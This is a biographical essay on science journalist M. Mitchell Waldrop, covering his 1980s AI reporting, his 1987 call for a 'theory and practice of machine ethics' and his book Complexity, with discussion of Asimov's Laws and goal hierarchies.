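# M. Mitchell Waldrop: from particle physics to science writing and artificial intelligence

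## Training in physics and journalism, and the first reporting jobs

M. Mitchell Waldrop, born in 1947, is an American science writer who trained as a particle physicist. He covered artificial intelligence (AI) for the journal *Science* in the 1980s and published a book on it, *Man-Made Minds*, in 1987. That year he also called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics", by which he meant working out how to build machines that follow ethical principles in their own decisions.

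### Two degrees at Wisconsin

Waldrop joined Phi Eta Sigma, an American honour society for first-year students, in 1965, and Phi Beta Kappa, the best-known honour society for the liberal arts and sciences, in 1969. He joined Sigma Xi, a society for research scientists, in 1973. He earned a doctorate in elementary particle physics from the University of Wisconsin in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, a short biography from 2001. He stayed on for a master's degree in journalism, which he finished in 1977.

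Elementary particle physics is the study of the smallest known constituents of matter, such as electrons and quarks, and of the forces between them. Some particle physicists run accelerators and detectors, while others work on the mathematical theory. Waldrop was apparently a theorist, since UW–Madison's *Waldrop to be science writer in residence in March* (2004) gives his doctorate as "theoretical physics", which is compatible with particle physics. The published biographies name neither his thesis nor his adviser, so his research problem remains unknown.

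His student jobs involved both physics and journalism. He taught for seven semesters as a teaching assistant, in courses that included introductory physics, remedial algebra and introductory news writing. As a research assistant, he wrote news releases and newsletter articles for a university-industry research programme.

None of Waldrop's biographical notes explains why he left research. On his personal website, *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, he calls himself a "Ph.D. physicist turned journalist and author", but also writes of what he has always tried to do "as a scientist and journalist", as if he still considered himself both. He describes that aim as seeing the large-scale patterns beneath surface appearances, and illustrates it with a Hubble telescope photograph of newborn galaxies in an apparently blank patch of sky. When he returned to Madison in March 2004 as science writer in residence,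 he titled his public lecture "Making Sense: Science's (and Journalism's) Secret Weapon". The website and the lecture title both date from decades into his second career, so they are poor evidence of what he was thinking in 1975.

### How far to trust the dates

Four institutions describe Waldrop's degrees and first jobs in nearly the same words, but these accounts don't corroborate one another because they are in effect reprints of one text, which probably came from Waldrop himself. The Computer History Museum's sentences also appear in the ScienceWriters meeting's *Mitch Waldrop*, a speaker biography from 2013, in Open Road Media's *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, a publisher's page, and in the Pulitzer Center's *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, which omits the years of the degrees.

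Two other sources help a little. The directory entry *Waldrop, M(orris) Mitchell* has a different layout and some details of its own, and it matches the common text on his years at his first two employers. UW–Madison, which awarded the degrees, confirms the two subjects, though not the years. The fuller version of its notice, Devitt (2004), *Waldrop to be science writer in residence*, repeats the phrase about theoretical physics, but it is the same announcement and so not independent evidence. Neither source establishes where he was an undergraduate. UW–Madison calls him a graduate with degrees in journalism and physics, but the master's and the doctorate would already explain that description.

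Still, the dates in these accounts don't conflict, and people seldom get such facts about themselves wrong, so it seems reasonable to accept them.

### Chemical & Engineering News

Waldrop's first reporting job was at *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, where he started as a writer in Washington in 1977. In 1978 he moved to Palo Alto, California, to head the magazine's West Coast bureau, and he stayed until 1980.

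Waldrop, a particle physicist, was not an obvious hire for a chemistry magazine. He covered the chemical sciences in general, including what rocks, oceans and atmospheres are made of on Earth and other planets. Reporting on earth and planetary science was useful preparation for his next job, because the two Voyager spacecraft were then on their way through the outer solar system, reaching Jupiter in 1979.

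### *Science* and its news section

Waldrop was a senior writer at *Science*, in Washington, from 1980 to 1991. *Science* is a research journal, but like its British rival *Nature* it also has a separate news section written by staff journalists. In the research papers, scientists report their own work, which other specialists review before the journal accepts it. For a news article, a reporter interviews researchers, reads their papers and tells readers from other fields what has happened and why it matters. Many readers of the news section are scientists themselves, and a few will know more about the subject than the reporter does.

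One of Waldrop's first pieces there, "Voyager 1 at Saturn", can look like a research paper when it is cited. It appeared in *Science* in 1980 (volume 210, pages 1107 to 1111), soon after Voyager 1 flew past Saturn that November. Edward Stone, the mission's chief scientist, and his colleague Ellis Miner published their own overview, "Voyager 1 Encounter with the Saturnian System", in the same journal in 1981 (volume 212, pages 159 to 163). Both articles run to five pages, and later literature on the mission cites them in the same format, so a reader who sees "Waldrop, *Science*, 1980" in a reference list cannot tell that it is a reporter's account rather than a researcher's. The same is true of citations of his articles on AI.

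Waldrop was a generalist in practice, though physics, space and astronomy were the subjects closest to his training. The Computer History Museum also lists molecular biology, psychology, neuroscience, computer science and AI, and at various times he wrote about chemistry, global change and science policy. His doctorate would have helped him with a story about particles or galaxies, but he presumably had to learn molecular biology from the people he interviewed, as any other reporter would.

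He also worked outside the journal. According to the directory entry, he contributed to Time-Life Books from 1986 to 1990 and joined an advisory panel for the National Air and Space Museum's public programmes in 1990. The entry also lists "Isaac Asimov seminars, 1984-91", without specifying his role. Asimov wrote science-fiction stories about the rules that robots should obey, and the seminars began three years before Waldrop's essay on machine ethics.

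## How he came to cover artificial intelligence at Science, 1980 to 1986

The Pulitzer Center's short biography of Waldrop lists AI among his subjects at *Science* but doesn't explain how he came to it. He probably started covering it because it became news. Computer science was part of his beat, and in the early 1980s AI grew from a small academic field into one that governments and large companies were paying for.

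### The AI boom

Most of the commercial excitement concerned expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. The standard example was XCon, earlier called R1, which worked out configurations for the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation sold. It went into service in 1981. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, companies curious about the technology had no other working commercial example to study until some years later. XCon eventually saved Digital $25 million a year. IBM was slower, and did not put an executive in charge of its AI projects until 1984.

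Governments were spending too. Warren (1982), in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*, discussed the Fifth Generation, a national project that Japan had announced in October 1981 to build highly innovative computers for the 1990s. The project alarmed Americans. Roberts (1983), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a piece for a computer trade magazine, thought it was the main reason AI was getting more public attention than ever. Two months later Roberts (1984), in another piece titled *Artificial Intelligence*, ranked AI with the transistor and the microprocessor as something that "changes the world and spawns new industries". The American programme, Strategic Computing, was run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It aimed to develop tanks that could steer themselves and expert systems that could help manage a battle as it happened.

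In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its annual convention in Austin, Texas. An account published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which gives grants to journalists, describes two rather separate crowds. Researchers debated how a program should reason from incomplete or wrong information, while visitors from business and the military went to sessions such as "AI in the Marketplace". The claim that AI had "finally come of age" appeared in one exhibitor's brochure for a kit to build expert systems. George Johnson describes it in *Machinery of the Mind* as a common refrain at the convention.

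Researchers who had been in the field longer were uneasy. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, put together a panel on the subject, and *AI Magazine* printed the discussion in fall 1985 as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott opened with a worst case set five years ahead, in which Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't drive, the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". McDermott didn't think it very likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public to prevent it. He asked Waldrop to represent the press on the panel.

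### The articles in *Science*

By then Waldrop had been covering AI for at least five months. *Science* ran his "The Necessity of Knowledge" in March 1984, "Natural Language Understanding" in April and "Artificial Intelligence in Parallel" in August. Their subjects were three of the field's main concerns at the time.

Expert systems were based on the idea that a program needs a large stock of facts and rules about its subject. A program for diagnosing infections, for example, has to contain much of what a specialist knows about bacteria and drugs. Early AI researchers had hoped that a few general methods of reasoning would work on almost any problem, but by the 1980s many had concluded that programs also needed this kind of knowledge. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, another of the panellists in Austin, thought this shift important enough to justify the sudden interest in AI. He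 also warned that theories of knowledge were weak, and that theories of how to use it were even weaker.

Understanding ordinary language poses the same difficulty. A well-known example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows at once that "they" are the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program needs some information about councils and demonstrations to interpret both correctly.

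Parallel computing concerned hardware. An ordinary computer of the period carried out one instruction at a time, while a parallel machine divides the work among many processors that run at once, somewhat as the brain's cells do. Chandrasekaran, who did not expect speed to help much, complained in Austin about people who thought that running 30,000 rules instead of a few would be enough.

So Waldrop was working through the field topic by topic, which looks more like a sustained project than occasional stories. It is not known whether he proposed it or an editor assigned it. His training presumably made the technical side easier. He told the audience in Austin that some reporters had taken predicate calculus, the formal logic that many AI programs relied on, and could "understand it very nicely".

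### Isaac Asimov's seminar

Waldrop arrived in Austin almost directly from a seminar in New York state that Isaac Asimov organised every year. The topic in 1984 was AI, and the plan was for people from all walks of life to spend several days drawing up a "human impact statement" for the technology. The phrase recalls the environmental impact statements that American law requires before large federal projects. Waldrop and Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, served on the "resource panel", which was there to answer questions.

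This helps explain the line "Isaac Asimov seminars, 1984-91" in the directory entry *Waldrop, M(orris) Mitchell*. If the dates are right, 1984 was his first year. The spring articles had already appeared, so it seems more likely that his reporting got him invited than that the seminar got him interested in AI.

The seminar probably belonged to a series that had been running for at least nine years. *A Week with Isaac Asimov* (Deming, 1975), a student's account of a four-day gathering at Rensselaerville, New York, describes the format. After each set of lectures, the organisers divided the audience into teams of about twelve, each with a leader and a scribe, and gave them two or three hours to answer a question and present the result to everyone else. One question was which three changes to the human body would do the most good. The answers included wings, better digestion, and voluntary control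 over fertility.

Waldrop judged the 1984 impact statement in a similar spirit, as "a combination of silliness and seriousness" without much informed insight into AI. He was interested in the questions people asked. People made almost no distinction between AI and computers in general, which he thought was probably reasonable because they were concerned with the effect of very capable machines, whatever technique the machines used.

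They were most passionate in their hopes for education, especially the possibility of computers teaching children. They were next most interested in what AI might reveal about human thought. They had a vaguer idea that computers could help with medical diagnosis, and a little interest in searching large databases. Waldrop noticed that this order was roughly the reverse of the AI researchers' own priorities, though he wasn't sure what to make of it.

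He considered the participants "a very good cross-section of the general public", which is doubtful. People who give up several days to discuss the future with Isaac Asimov are not typical, and Deming had found the 1975 crowd a mixture of well-off dilettantes, loud intellectuals and science-fiction enthusiasts. The seminar is therefore poor evidence of how many laypeople held these views, though it is decent evidence that some did.

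### What Waldrop told the researchers

The other speakers on the panel mostly discussed whether people expected too much of AI. Waldrop said that exaggerated fears were just as strong, and he sorted the ones he had heard into three "anxieties".

He named one fear, that computers would erode freedom and privacy, after Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *1984*. It extended even to the teaching programs people were so enthusiastic about, since whoever writes them controls what children learn. Waldrop detected an assumption that some large, manipulative power structure would always be in charge.

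The "Frankenstein Anxiety" was the fear of being replaced and losing one's job, though the name more often refers to a creation that turns on its maker. Nothing in Waldrop's account of the seminar suggests that participants worried about machines acting on their own goals, a subject much closer to his 1987 essay on machine ethics.

The "Modern Times Anxiety", presumably named after Charlie Chaplin's film about a factory worker, was the fear of becoming a cog. People expected computers to be rigid, and to force everyone else to be rigid too as computers grew more powerful.

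Waldrop then turned to press coverage of AI, which everyone at the convention seemed to agree was abysmal. He did not defend it. He told them he had plenty to say about "imbecile reporters", but his colleagues had heard that speech before. He blamed the poor coverage on a disagreement between reporters and AI researchers about what the real issues were, rather than on deadlines, lack of space or the appetite for dramatic headlines. Reporters asked about jobs, privacy and schools because they belonged to the society they wrote for, while the researchers wanted to talk about their programs.

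He therefore advised researchers to work out what a good story about AI would look like, and to decide what they wanted to communicate before a reporter arrived. Few reporters would find the latest work on "nonmonotonic, backward chaining" compelling. The phrase refers, roughly, to reasoning that starts from a goal and looks for facts to support it, and that can withdraw a conclusion when new facts come in. An expert system that the researcher hoped to start selling next month would make a reporter suspicious. He thought that laughing at the press at meetings didn't help anybody. Nothing could be done about the worthless reporters, in his view, but it was worth helping the conscientious ones who were merely confused and short of time.

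Waldrop also wanted the field to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue", by which he now meant public fears in general. He anticipated the excuse that robots, not AI, were taking factory jobs, and pointed out that AI researchers were designing the robots' vision systems. He expected expert systems to put people out of work, at least for a time, and thought those people would not be happy to lose a career to "some superanimated VisiCalc" (VisiCalc was the first popular spreadsheet program). Governments and credit card companies could misuse large databases, and he could imagine a program that understood language well enough to monitor telephone calls. He granted that Hitler had built a totalitarian state without computers, but thought computers could make such tendencies worse.

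He argued that if the public expects physicists to be concerned about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, it can reasonably expect AI researchers to be concerned about the human impact of their work. He wanted the AI community as a whole to think soberly about the long run and take some kind of position, but he said he wasn't asking for leftist rhetoric or alarmism. AI could also make computers flexible and personal, and create a great deal of wealth.

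Physicists took up arms control after they had built the bomb, and chemists could point to actual waste, but in 1984 the panellists had trouble listing expert systems in regular use. This difference could be held against Waldrop's comparison, but it arguably helps him, since it is easier to think about harms before an industry depends on ignoring them. A bigger weakness is that he never said what position the community should take. He did argue that researchers had a selfish reason to find one, because if they had something substantive to say about these issues, reporters would not have to strain for "Gee whiz" headlines.

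### Schank's reply and the discussion

Roger Schank, a Yale researcher known for his work on language understanding, thought the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". When he started out twenty years earlier, people he told about his work were surprised that computers couldn't already do it. He expected the public to keep believing they could, whatever *Time* and *Newsweek* printed. He granted that *Science* had responsible reporters, but said that few members of the public read it.

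Schank was worried about big business. Schlumberger, Xerox, Texas Instruments, Exxon and others had all set up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained people, so many of the staff had learned AI from a book. He feared that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and research money would dry up. He also thought expectations were in one sense too low, because young researchers were building products and forgetting that AI was an unsolved scientific problem. Schank had just started a company too, and he admitted that he had once promised results within ten years and not delivered them.

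John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had developed R1, doubted that disappointment would do so much damage. The business people he dealt with were cautious, and he often had to suggest more ambitious uses for a system than they had imagined. An audience member disagreed, saying that companies which trained their staff with a book and a tutorial had high hopes, and that much of the money was in those companies. Another, from a very large company, tried to reassure the audience by saying that his group was already trying to drop the term "AI". Drew McDermott had included the renaming of projects among the symptoms in his worst case.

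Waldrop sided with John McDermott when someone asked what could be done about sensational stories on thinking machines. He said laypeople had "sublime confidence" that researchers could do anything, but their ideas became modest once the talk turned to particulars. At the seminar he had repeatedly had to encourage people to imagine a teaching machine that could do more. That fits with the exaggerated hopes he had described earlier, if people exaggerated what the technology could do in general but not what they expected to use. He thought sensationalism would pass when the press found something else to be excited about, and was surprised that Michael Jackson hadn't ended it already. He added that AI researchers seemed to assume that everyone else was inflexible and incapable of learning, "not unlike computers", when most people were fairly sensible.

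He conceded, though, that he didn't know how much the sensational coverage affected serious decision makers, and Schank's argument was strongest on this point. From about 1987 companies largely stopped buying specialised AI computers and DARPA cut its support. The downturn came more from disappointed customers and funders, as Schank had feared, than from newspaper coverage.

Waldrop drew on physics to answer Schank's other worry, that commercial work was crowding out science. An audience member had asked whether AI might go the way of the airship or the steam engine, technologies that worked but never became, or did not remain, major commercial forces. Waldrop replied that the people who developed the steam engine were only trying to solve immediate problems, but to improve it they had to understand heat and work, and so they discovered thermodynamics. His example was Sadi Carnot, a French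 engineer who wanted to know how efficient an engine could be. In 1824 Carnot found a limit that depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at 400 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most a quarter of that heat into work.

The analogy supports Waldrop's claim that hard practical problems can lead to basic science "in the long run", but steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century before Carnot published. The science also depended on someone willing to study engines in general rather than work on the next one, and Schank complained that AI was running short of such people.

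## Man-Made Minds and the 1987 essay on machine ethics

Walker and Company of New York published Waldrop's *Man-Made Minds: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* in 1987. That spring *AI Magazine* printed an excerpt, "A Question of Responsibility". In recent years, more people have probably read the excerpt's paragraph on machine ethics than the rest of the book.

### The book

Waldrop wrote *Man-Made Minds* (1987) while on the staff of *Science*, and it probably grew out of his reporting there. His 1984 articles on knowledge, language and parallel computing had already covered much of what a general book on AI would have to explain. A library record lists 280 illustrated pages, 18 of them bibliography. That is long for a popular book's bibliography, so he had presumably read a good deal of the technical literature as well as interviewing people. Walker priced the paperback at $14.95, evidently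 with general readers in mind.

The subtitle was badly timed, since the downturn in AI began at about the same time. *Artificial Intelligence: Making Up Our Minds*, David King's review for *The Scientist*, covered the book together with Stuart Goldkind's *Machines and Intelligence*, a monograph on the arguments that AI is impossible. King observed that after 30 years, investigators and critics still disagreed about what AI covered and whether anyone could achieve it. He wondered whether software that used AI techniques should carry a warning that the science behind it might not be possible.

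King treated both books as up-to-date summaries of that debate. This is an odd description of Waldrop's book if the excerpt is typical, because there he largely assumes that machines will become intelligent and asks what values they will have.

The excerpt reached a more specialised audience than the book. *AI Magazine* belonged to the AAAI, the association whose convention Waldrop had addressed in 1984. The contents page of *Vol. 8 No. 1* (1987) lists his essay first, starting on page 28, and the next article starts on page 40. In 1984 he had asked AI researchers to take a position on the human effects of their work without suggesting one, and the essay at least began to suggest one.

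### Asimov's Three Laws

The essay opens with Isaac Asimov in 1940, a young science-fiction fan who was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators. Asimov started writing about robots that were ordinary products of engineering, with safeguards built into their brains. He called the safeguards the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing.
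2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Waldrop admired how Asimov had changed the Frankenstein story, but he warned that engineering rationality isn't the same as wisdom. A robot could follow its safeguards perfectly and still behave terribly if the engineers had left something out.

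Asimov knew this, and many of his plots depend on it. Roger Clarke pointed out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) that the Laws are simple and appear to rule out using robots for evil, but work less well in the stories. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, gave an example in *Scientific American* in 2010. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), bullies order a robot to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey. He can't defend himself without hurting them, which the First Law forbids, and self-protection ranks last among the Laws. The result is plainly wrong even though the robot hasn't malfunctioned.

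So when Waldrop called for a machine ethics "in the spirit of" the Three Laws, he presumably meant the general idea of designing safeguards in from the start, not those particular rules.

### Values that nobody meant to build in

Waldrop's main claim was that an intelligent machine will have values and assumptions built into it even if its programmers never meant to put any there. This is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a diagnostic program recommends an antibiotic whenever the probability of infection, *p*, is above some threshold. If treating a real infection does an amount of good *B*, and giving the drug needlessly does an amount of harm *H*, then treatment is worthwhile when

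*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

At a threshold of 10 per cent, the two sides are equal when *B* is nine times *H*. A programmer who sets the threshold there has in effect decided that a missed infection is nine times as bad as a needless prescription, even if they chose 10 only because it is a round number. Deciding what counts towards *H* is a second judgement. *H* might include the patient's side effects but leave out the drug-resistant bacteria that other patients will catch later.

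Waldrop concluded that people must "think carefully and explicitly" about these built-in values, which seems hard to deny. He then went further: "Perhaps what we need is, in fact, a theory and practice of machine ethics."

The second step doesn't follow from the first. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, calls it "dubious" to infer that there must be an ethics for machines if machines act in ethically relevant ways. In the antibiotic example, a hospital committee could choose the threshold and defend it in public. The program would then embody a carefully considered value without doing any moral reasoning.

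To get from built-in values to machines that make ethical choices, Waldrop also had to assume that designers can't settle every case beforehand. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the case for giving values to autonomous systems in the same terms. If people can't predict what a system will do or what goals it will pursue, values might still keep its behaviour acceptable. This premise was weak for the expert systems of 1987, which did one narrow job each, but it is much stronger for software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Waldrop was writing about the machines he expected rather than the ones on sale, and his "perhaps" suggests he knew the argument had a gap.

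### Carbonell's goal hierarchies

Waldrop thought the work of Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, offered "a glimmer" of how computers might make ethical choices. Carbonell had developed a model of what he called subjective understanding for his doctorate at Yale. He worked there with Roger Schank, who later sat beside Waldrop on the Austin panel.

Carbonell's best-known program from this period was POLITICS. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, a philosophy database, it simulated how people with a given ideology understand and respond to world events. It represented the ideology as a hierarchy of goals. For example, two versions of such a program could be given the report that Congress has voted to fund a new missile submarine. One ranks containing the Soviet Union above slowing the arms race, and the other reverses the order. The first would work out how the submarine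 affects the military balance and approve, while the second would work out how Moscow is likely to respond and object. Both use the same facts and rules of inference, but the ranking affects which consequences the program looks for as well as its verdict. This feature interested Waldrop: goals "guide their reasoning processes in certain directions and not in others".

Waldrop thought it might be possible to write a hierarchy of goals that embodied ethical concepts. A simple hierarchy for a nursing robot might put preventing harm to the patient first, respecting the patient's wishes second, and finishing the round on time third. To choose between two actions, the robot would compare them on the first goal and move down the list only if they tied. If a patient refused some medicine and asked the robot not to tell anyone, the robot could keep quiet or call a doctor.

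If the medicine is an antibiotic for a dangerous infection, keeping quiet risks serious harm, so the robot calls the doctor, which seems right. But if it's a mild painkiller, keeping quiet still means slightly more discomfort, so the robot calls the doctor again, and will do so over every trivial refusal. Reversing the top two goals fixes the painkiller case, but then the robot also keeps quiet while the infection spreads.

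One way out is to define "harm" so that brief discomfort doesn't count. Then the original ranking works, but somebody has to decide how long "brief" is, whether anxiety counts, and what to do about a patient who dreads pain more than most. Waldrop wrote that the hard part, "as always", would be "formulating precisely what those concepts ought to be". The "as always" seems to reflect his years of reporting on expert systems, which had the same bottleneck. The programming was manageable, but specialists struggled to state what they knew.

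Philosophers still make this complaint. In a 2025 article from Texas A&M, the philosopher Martin Peterson argues that nobody can get AI to do what people want without being very clear about terms such as "bias", "fairness" and "safety". He thinks better training data won't remove the ambiguity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that Waldrop may have been too optimistic. It argues that most human values are implicit, so people don't know they are relying on them, and that the number of relevant values grows the more one thinks about it. If so, people may be unable to formulate their values precisely, even if they try very hard.

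Susan Anderson's objection is to ranking itself. She made it in *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview published by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021). Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, she holds that every duty is *prima facie*, meaning that it counts whenever it is relevant but a stronger duty can override it. In a strict hierarchy the top duty always wins, however little is at stake, which is what went wrong with the painkiller. She was criticising Asimov's Laws, but the point also applies to a strict hierarchy of goals.

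Waldrop has a partial defence, because Carbonell's model wasn't as rigid as my nursing robot's list would be if nobody could revise it.

Carbonell (1979), in *The Counterplanning Process*, modelled a reasoner whose goals change with the situation and who can compromise on a goal or replace it with another. The model allows for weighing one goal against another, but doesn't specify how much weight each should have.

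Michael Anderson's answer is to start from cases, so that nobody has to define "harm" in advance. If ethicists agree that the robot should call the doctor about the antibiotic and keep quiet about the painkiller, a program can look for a principle that fits both verdicts and apply it to new cases. But the method needs agreed verdicts to learn from, and people agree least about the cases where they would most like some help.

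Waldrop's hierarchy is what researchers now call a top-down approach, in which designers encode the norms before the machine starts work. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe the usual trade-off between top-down rules, which can't cover every situation, and bottom-up learning from examples, which may teach a machine something its designers didn't want. Developers of language models rely heavily on learning, using people's preferences between a model's answers as rewards in training. This avoids some of the work of formulating norms that Waldrop expected, but makes it harder to know what the model has learned.

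### The computer as a mirror

Waldrop thought that trying to build ethical machines would be worthwhile even apart from its practical use, because it would make people re-examine their ideas of right and wrong, just as trying to give computers intelligence had forced researchers to look closely at what intelligence is. He acknowledged that religion and philosophy had been doing this for millennia, but people would now have to explain themselves to something that had no knowledge of them. He called the computer "the proverbial Martian" and said this made it "like a mirror", because the more people had to explain, the better they might understand themselves.

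The nursing robot gives this some support. Most nurses could handle both refusals without being able to say what rule they were following, and it takes a machine that follows "prevent harm first" literally to show that this isn't their rule. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson similarly hoped that machine ethics would make people clearer about ethics and perhaps inspire them to behave better. She doesn't want machines to copy human values, though, since humans often behave badly. Waldrop's image of a mirror is compatible with her view, because people sometimes use a mirror to see what needs fixing.

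Waldrop's Martian analogy has aged less well. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about ethics, so nobody has to explain promises or cruelty to it from scratch. People can now get plausible moral judgements from a machine without explaining ethics to it, and so without the self-examination Waldrop hoped for.

### Did Waldrop coin "machine ethics"?

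Reference works often credit Waldrop with the term "machine ethics". An older version of the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics* said only that the first use "seems to be" his. This caution was sensible because the term joins two common words, and Waldrop didn't present it as new or formally define it.

The similar phrase "computer ethics" was also already in use. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) traces it to a 1978 paper by Deborah Johnson, with Walter Maner's use of it in 1980 as the other possible origin. By 1985 the subject had a textbook. Computer ethics was mainly about what people do with computers, while Waldrop was asking about the values inside the machine, but it would have been easy to change "computer" to "machine".

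Waldrop didn't originate the topic, even if he was the first to call it machine ethics. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that increasingly complex programming raised "questions of a quasi-moral and a quasi-human nature". Wiener compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants both intelligence and obedience, and noted that the two don't go together very well. That is already a problem for Asimov's Second Law. *Responsible Computers?* (Wilks, 1985) discussed how people might apply blame and punishment to computers, and how computers might take on social obligations. *AI Magazine* itself had published LaChat's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* in 1986.

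Harris records a rival claim to the name on behalf of J. Storrs Hall, for work published in 2000. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson recalled that he and his colleagues "first conceived the idea of Machine Ethics at the turn of the century", when most people regarded it as science fiction. Neither was the first use of the phrase, since Waldrop's essay appeared in 1987.

However, Anderson was talking about a research programme, and his claim to that is much stronger. He, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen published "Towards Machine Ethics" in 2004, and later wrote programs that applied ethical theories to particular cases. Waldrop had called for a theory and practice of machine ethics but supplied neither. It is unclear whether the Andersons had read his essay, and they could easily have arrived at the term independently.

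Waldrop's is therefore best described as the earliest known use. Nobody seems to have produced an earlier one, though one may still turn up.

Recent researchers generally begin their accounts of machine ethics with people other than Waldrop. Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace the field to the Andersons and to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whom they count among the first to formalise it and its name. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* cites work from 2004 onwards in its passage on machine ethics. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applies the term to language models and distinguishes it from computer ethics much as the Andersons did. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes closest to Waldrop's point that values are hard to state precisely, but it cites writers from 2011 and later on the complexity of values.

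## Books on complexity and computing, and editing at Nature, 1991 to the present

Waldrop left the staff of *Science* in 1991, after eleven years, and freelanced until 2003. He remained a contributing correspondent for the journal until 1994 and wrote features for magazines including *Scientific American* and *Fast Company*. His main works from this period are two long books, *Complexity* (1992) and *The Dream Machine* (2001).

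### *Complexity* and the Santa Fe Institute

*Complexity: The Emerging Science at the Edge of Order and Chaos* is as much about the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico as about the science in its title. The institute was founded in 1984, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Complexity*, a review of Roger Lewin's rival book. Its founders included George Cowan, a chemist from the nearby Los Alamos laboratory, and the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Philip Anderson, both Nobel laureates. They wanted economists, biologists and physicists to work on problems together. Horgan (1995), in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, counted six full-time researchers there and 50 "external faculty" who worked elsewhere.

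Complexity science studies how many simple interacting parts, such as traders in a market or cells in an immune system, produce organised behaviour that none of them plans. In *Focusing on Complexity and Those Who Study It*, his 1992 review of Waldrop's book, the physicist Daniel Stein used hurricanes to explain what kind of understanding the researchers hoped for. Nobody can predict exactly when a hurricane will form, but a few appear every autumn and behave in fairly familiar ways.

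The book first introduces Brian Arthur, an economist who worked on increasing returns. Standard economics relies mostly on diminishing returns, which push a market back towards balance. When a product is scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers make more of it and the price falls again. Arthur was interested in markets where a lead tends to grow.

Suppose two incompatible video formats, V and B, go on sale together. Half the buyers prefer V by 10 points and half prefer B by 10. Every machine sold adds 1 point to the appeal of its format, because shops then stock more tapes for it. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first they all choose their favourite. But if V gets 11 sales ahead, the extra tapes outweigh the 10-point preference, and even people who prefer B buy V. After that, V's lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets 11 ahead. One format will eventually get that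 far ahead, after 121 sales on average.

If B now has a sharper picture, worth 5 points to everybody, it needs a lead of only 6 to win over V's supporters, while V needs a lead of 16 to win over B's. The chance that V reaches its required lead first is 6 in 22, or about 27 per cent. When it does, the market settles on the format that is worse for buyers overall, an outcome economists call lock-in, although every buyer made a sensible choice.

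Arthur drew the political conclusion that a free market "might not produce the best of all possible worlds", according to Domsalla's *Complexity Precis*, a set of student notes with long quotations from the book. Arthur thought Washington had hurt American industry by treating high technology like bulk commodities and so ignoring the value of an early lead.

The book's best-known example, the victory of VHS over Beta video recorders, is weaker than the theory. Beta was slightly better technically, according to *Introduction and Chapter One* (2001), a reader's summary. But early VHS cassettes could record for two hours and early Beta cassettes for only one, which is too short for most films, so buyers may simply have preferred VHS. Showing lock-in requires evidence that the losing product was better in the ways buyers cared about, which is hard to establish once it has disappeared from the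 shops.

### Holland, Langton and artificial life

In *Complexity*, Waldrop also returned to AI, this time through the work of John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Holland wanted programs to find their own rules instead of getting them from "knowledge engineers" who spent months questioning specialists. In his scheme, a program starts with many rules that compete to control what it does, and rules that lead to a reward grow stronger. The program also combines pieces of its successful rules to make new ones, roughly as sexual reproduction mixes genes, and drops the rules that do badly. This addresses the bottleneck that Waldrop had described in *Man-Made Minds*, because the knowledge doesn't have to be stated in advance, although someone still has to decide what counts as a reward.

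Christopher Langton organised the first workshop on artificial life, at Los Alamos in 1987, and gave the field its name. Its researchers try to learn about living things by building systems, usually in software, that behave like them. In a comment printed with Langton's *A Dynamical Pattern* (1996), the computer designer Daniel Hillis calls him the field's "central guru".

Much of Langton's work used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. Some rules kill every pattern almost at once, some produce patterns that freeze, and others produce endless disorder. A few produce structures that travel, split and recombine. Langton wanted a number that would predict which kind of behaviour a rule produces. For a grid whose cells are either alive or dead, he used the share of possible neighbourhoods that leave a cell alive at the next step.

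The best-known rule of this kind is the Game of Life. A cell and its eight neighbours can be in 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three neighbours are alive, which happens in 56 arrangements. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, which happens in another 28 + 56 = 84. Langton's number for the Game of Life is therefore 140/512, or about 0.27. When the number is 0, everything dies, and when it is near 0.5, most rules are chaotic.

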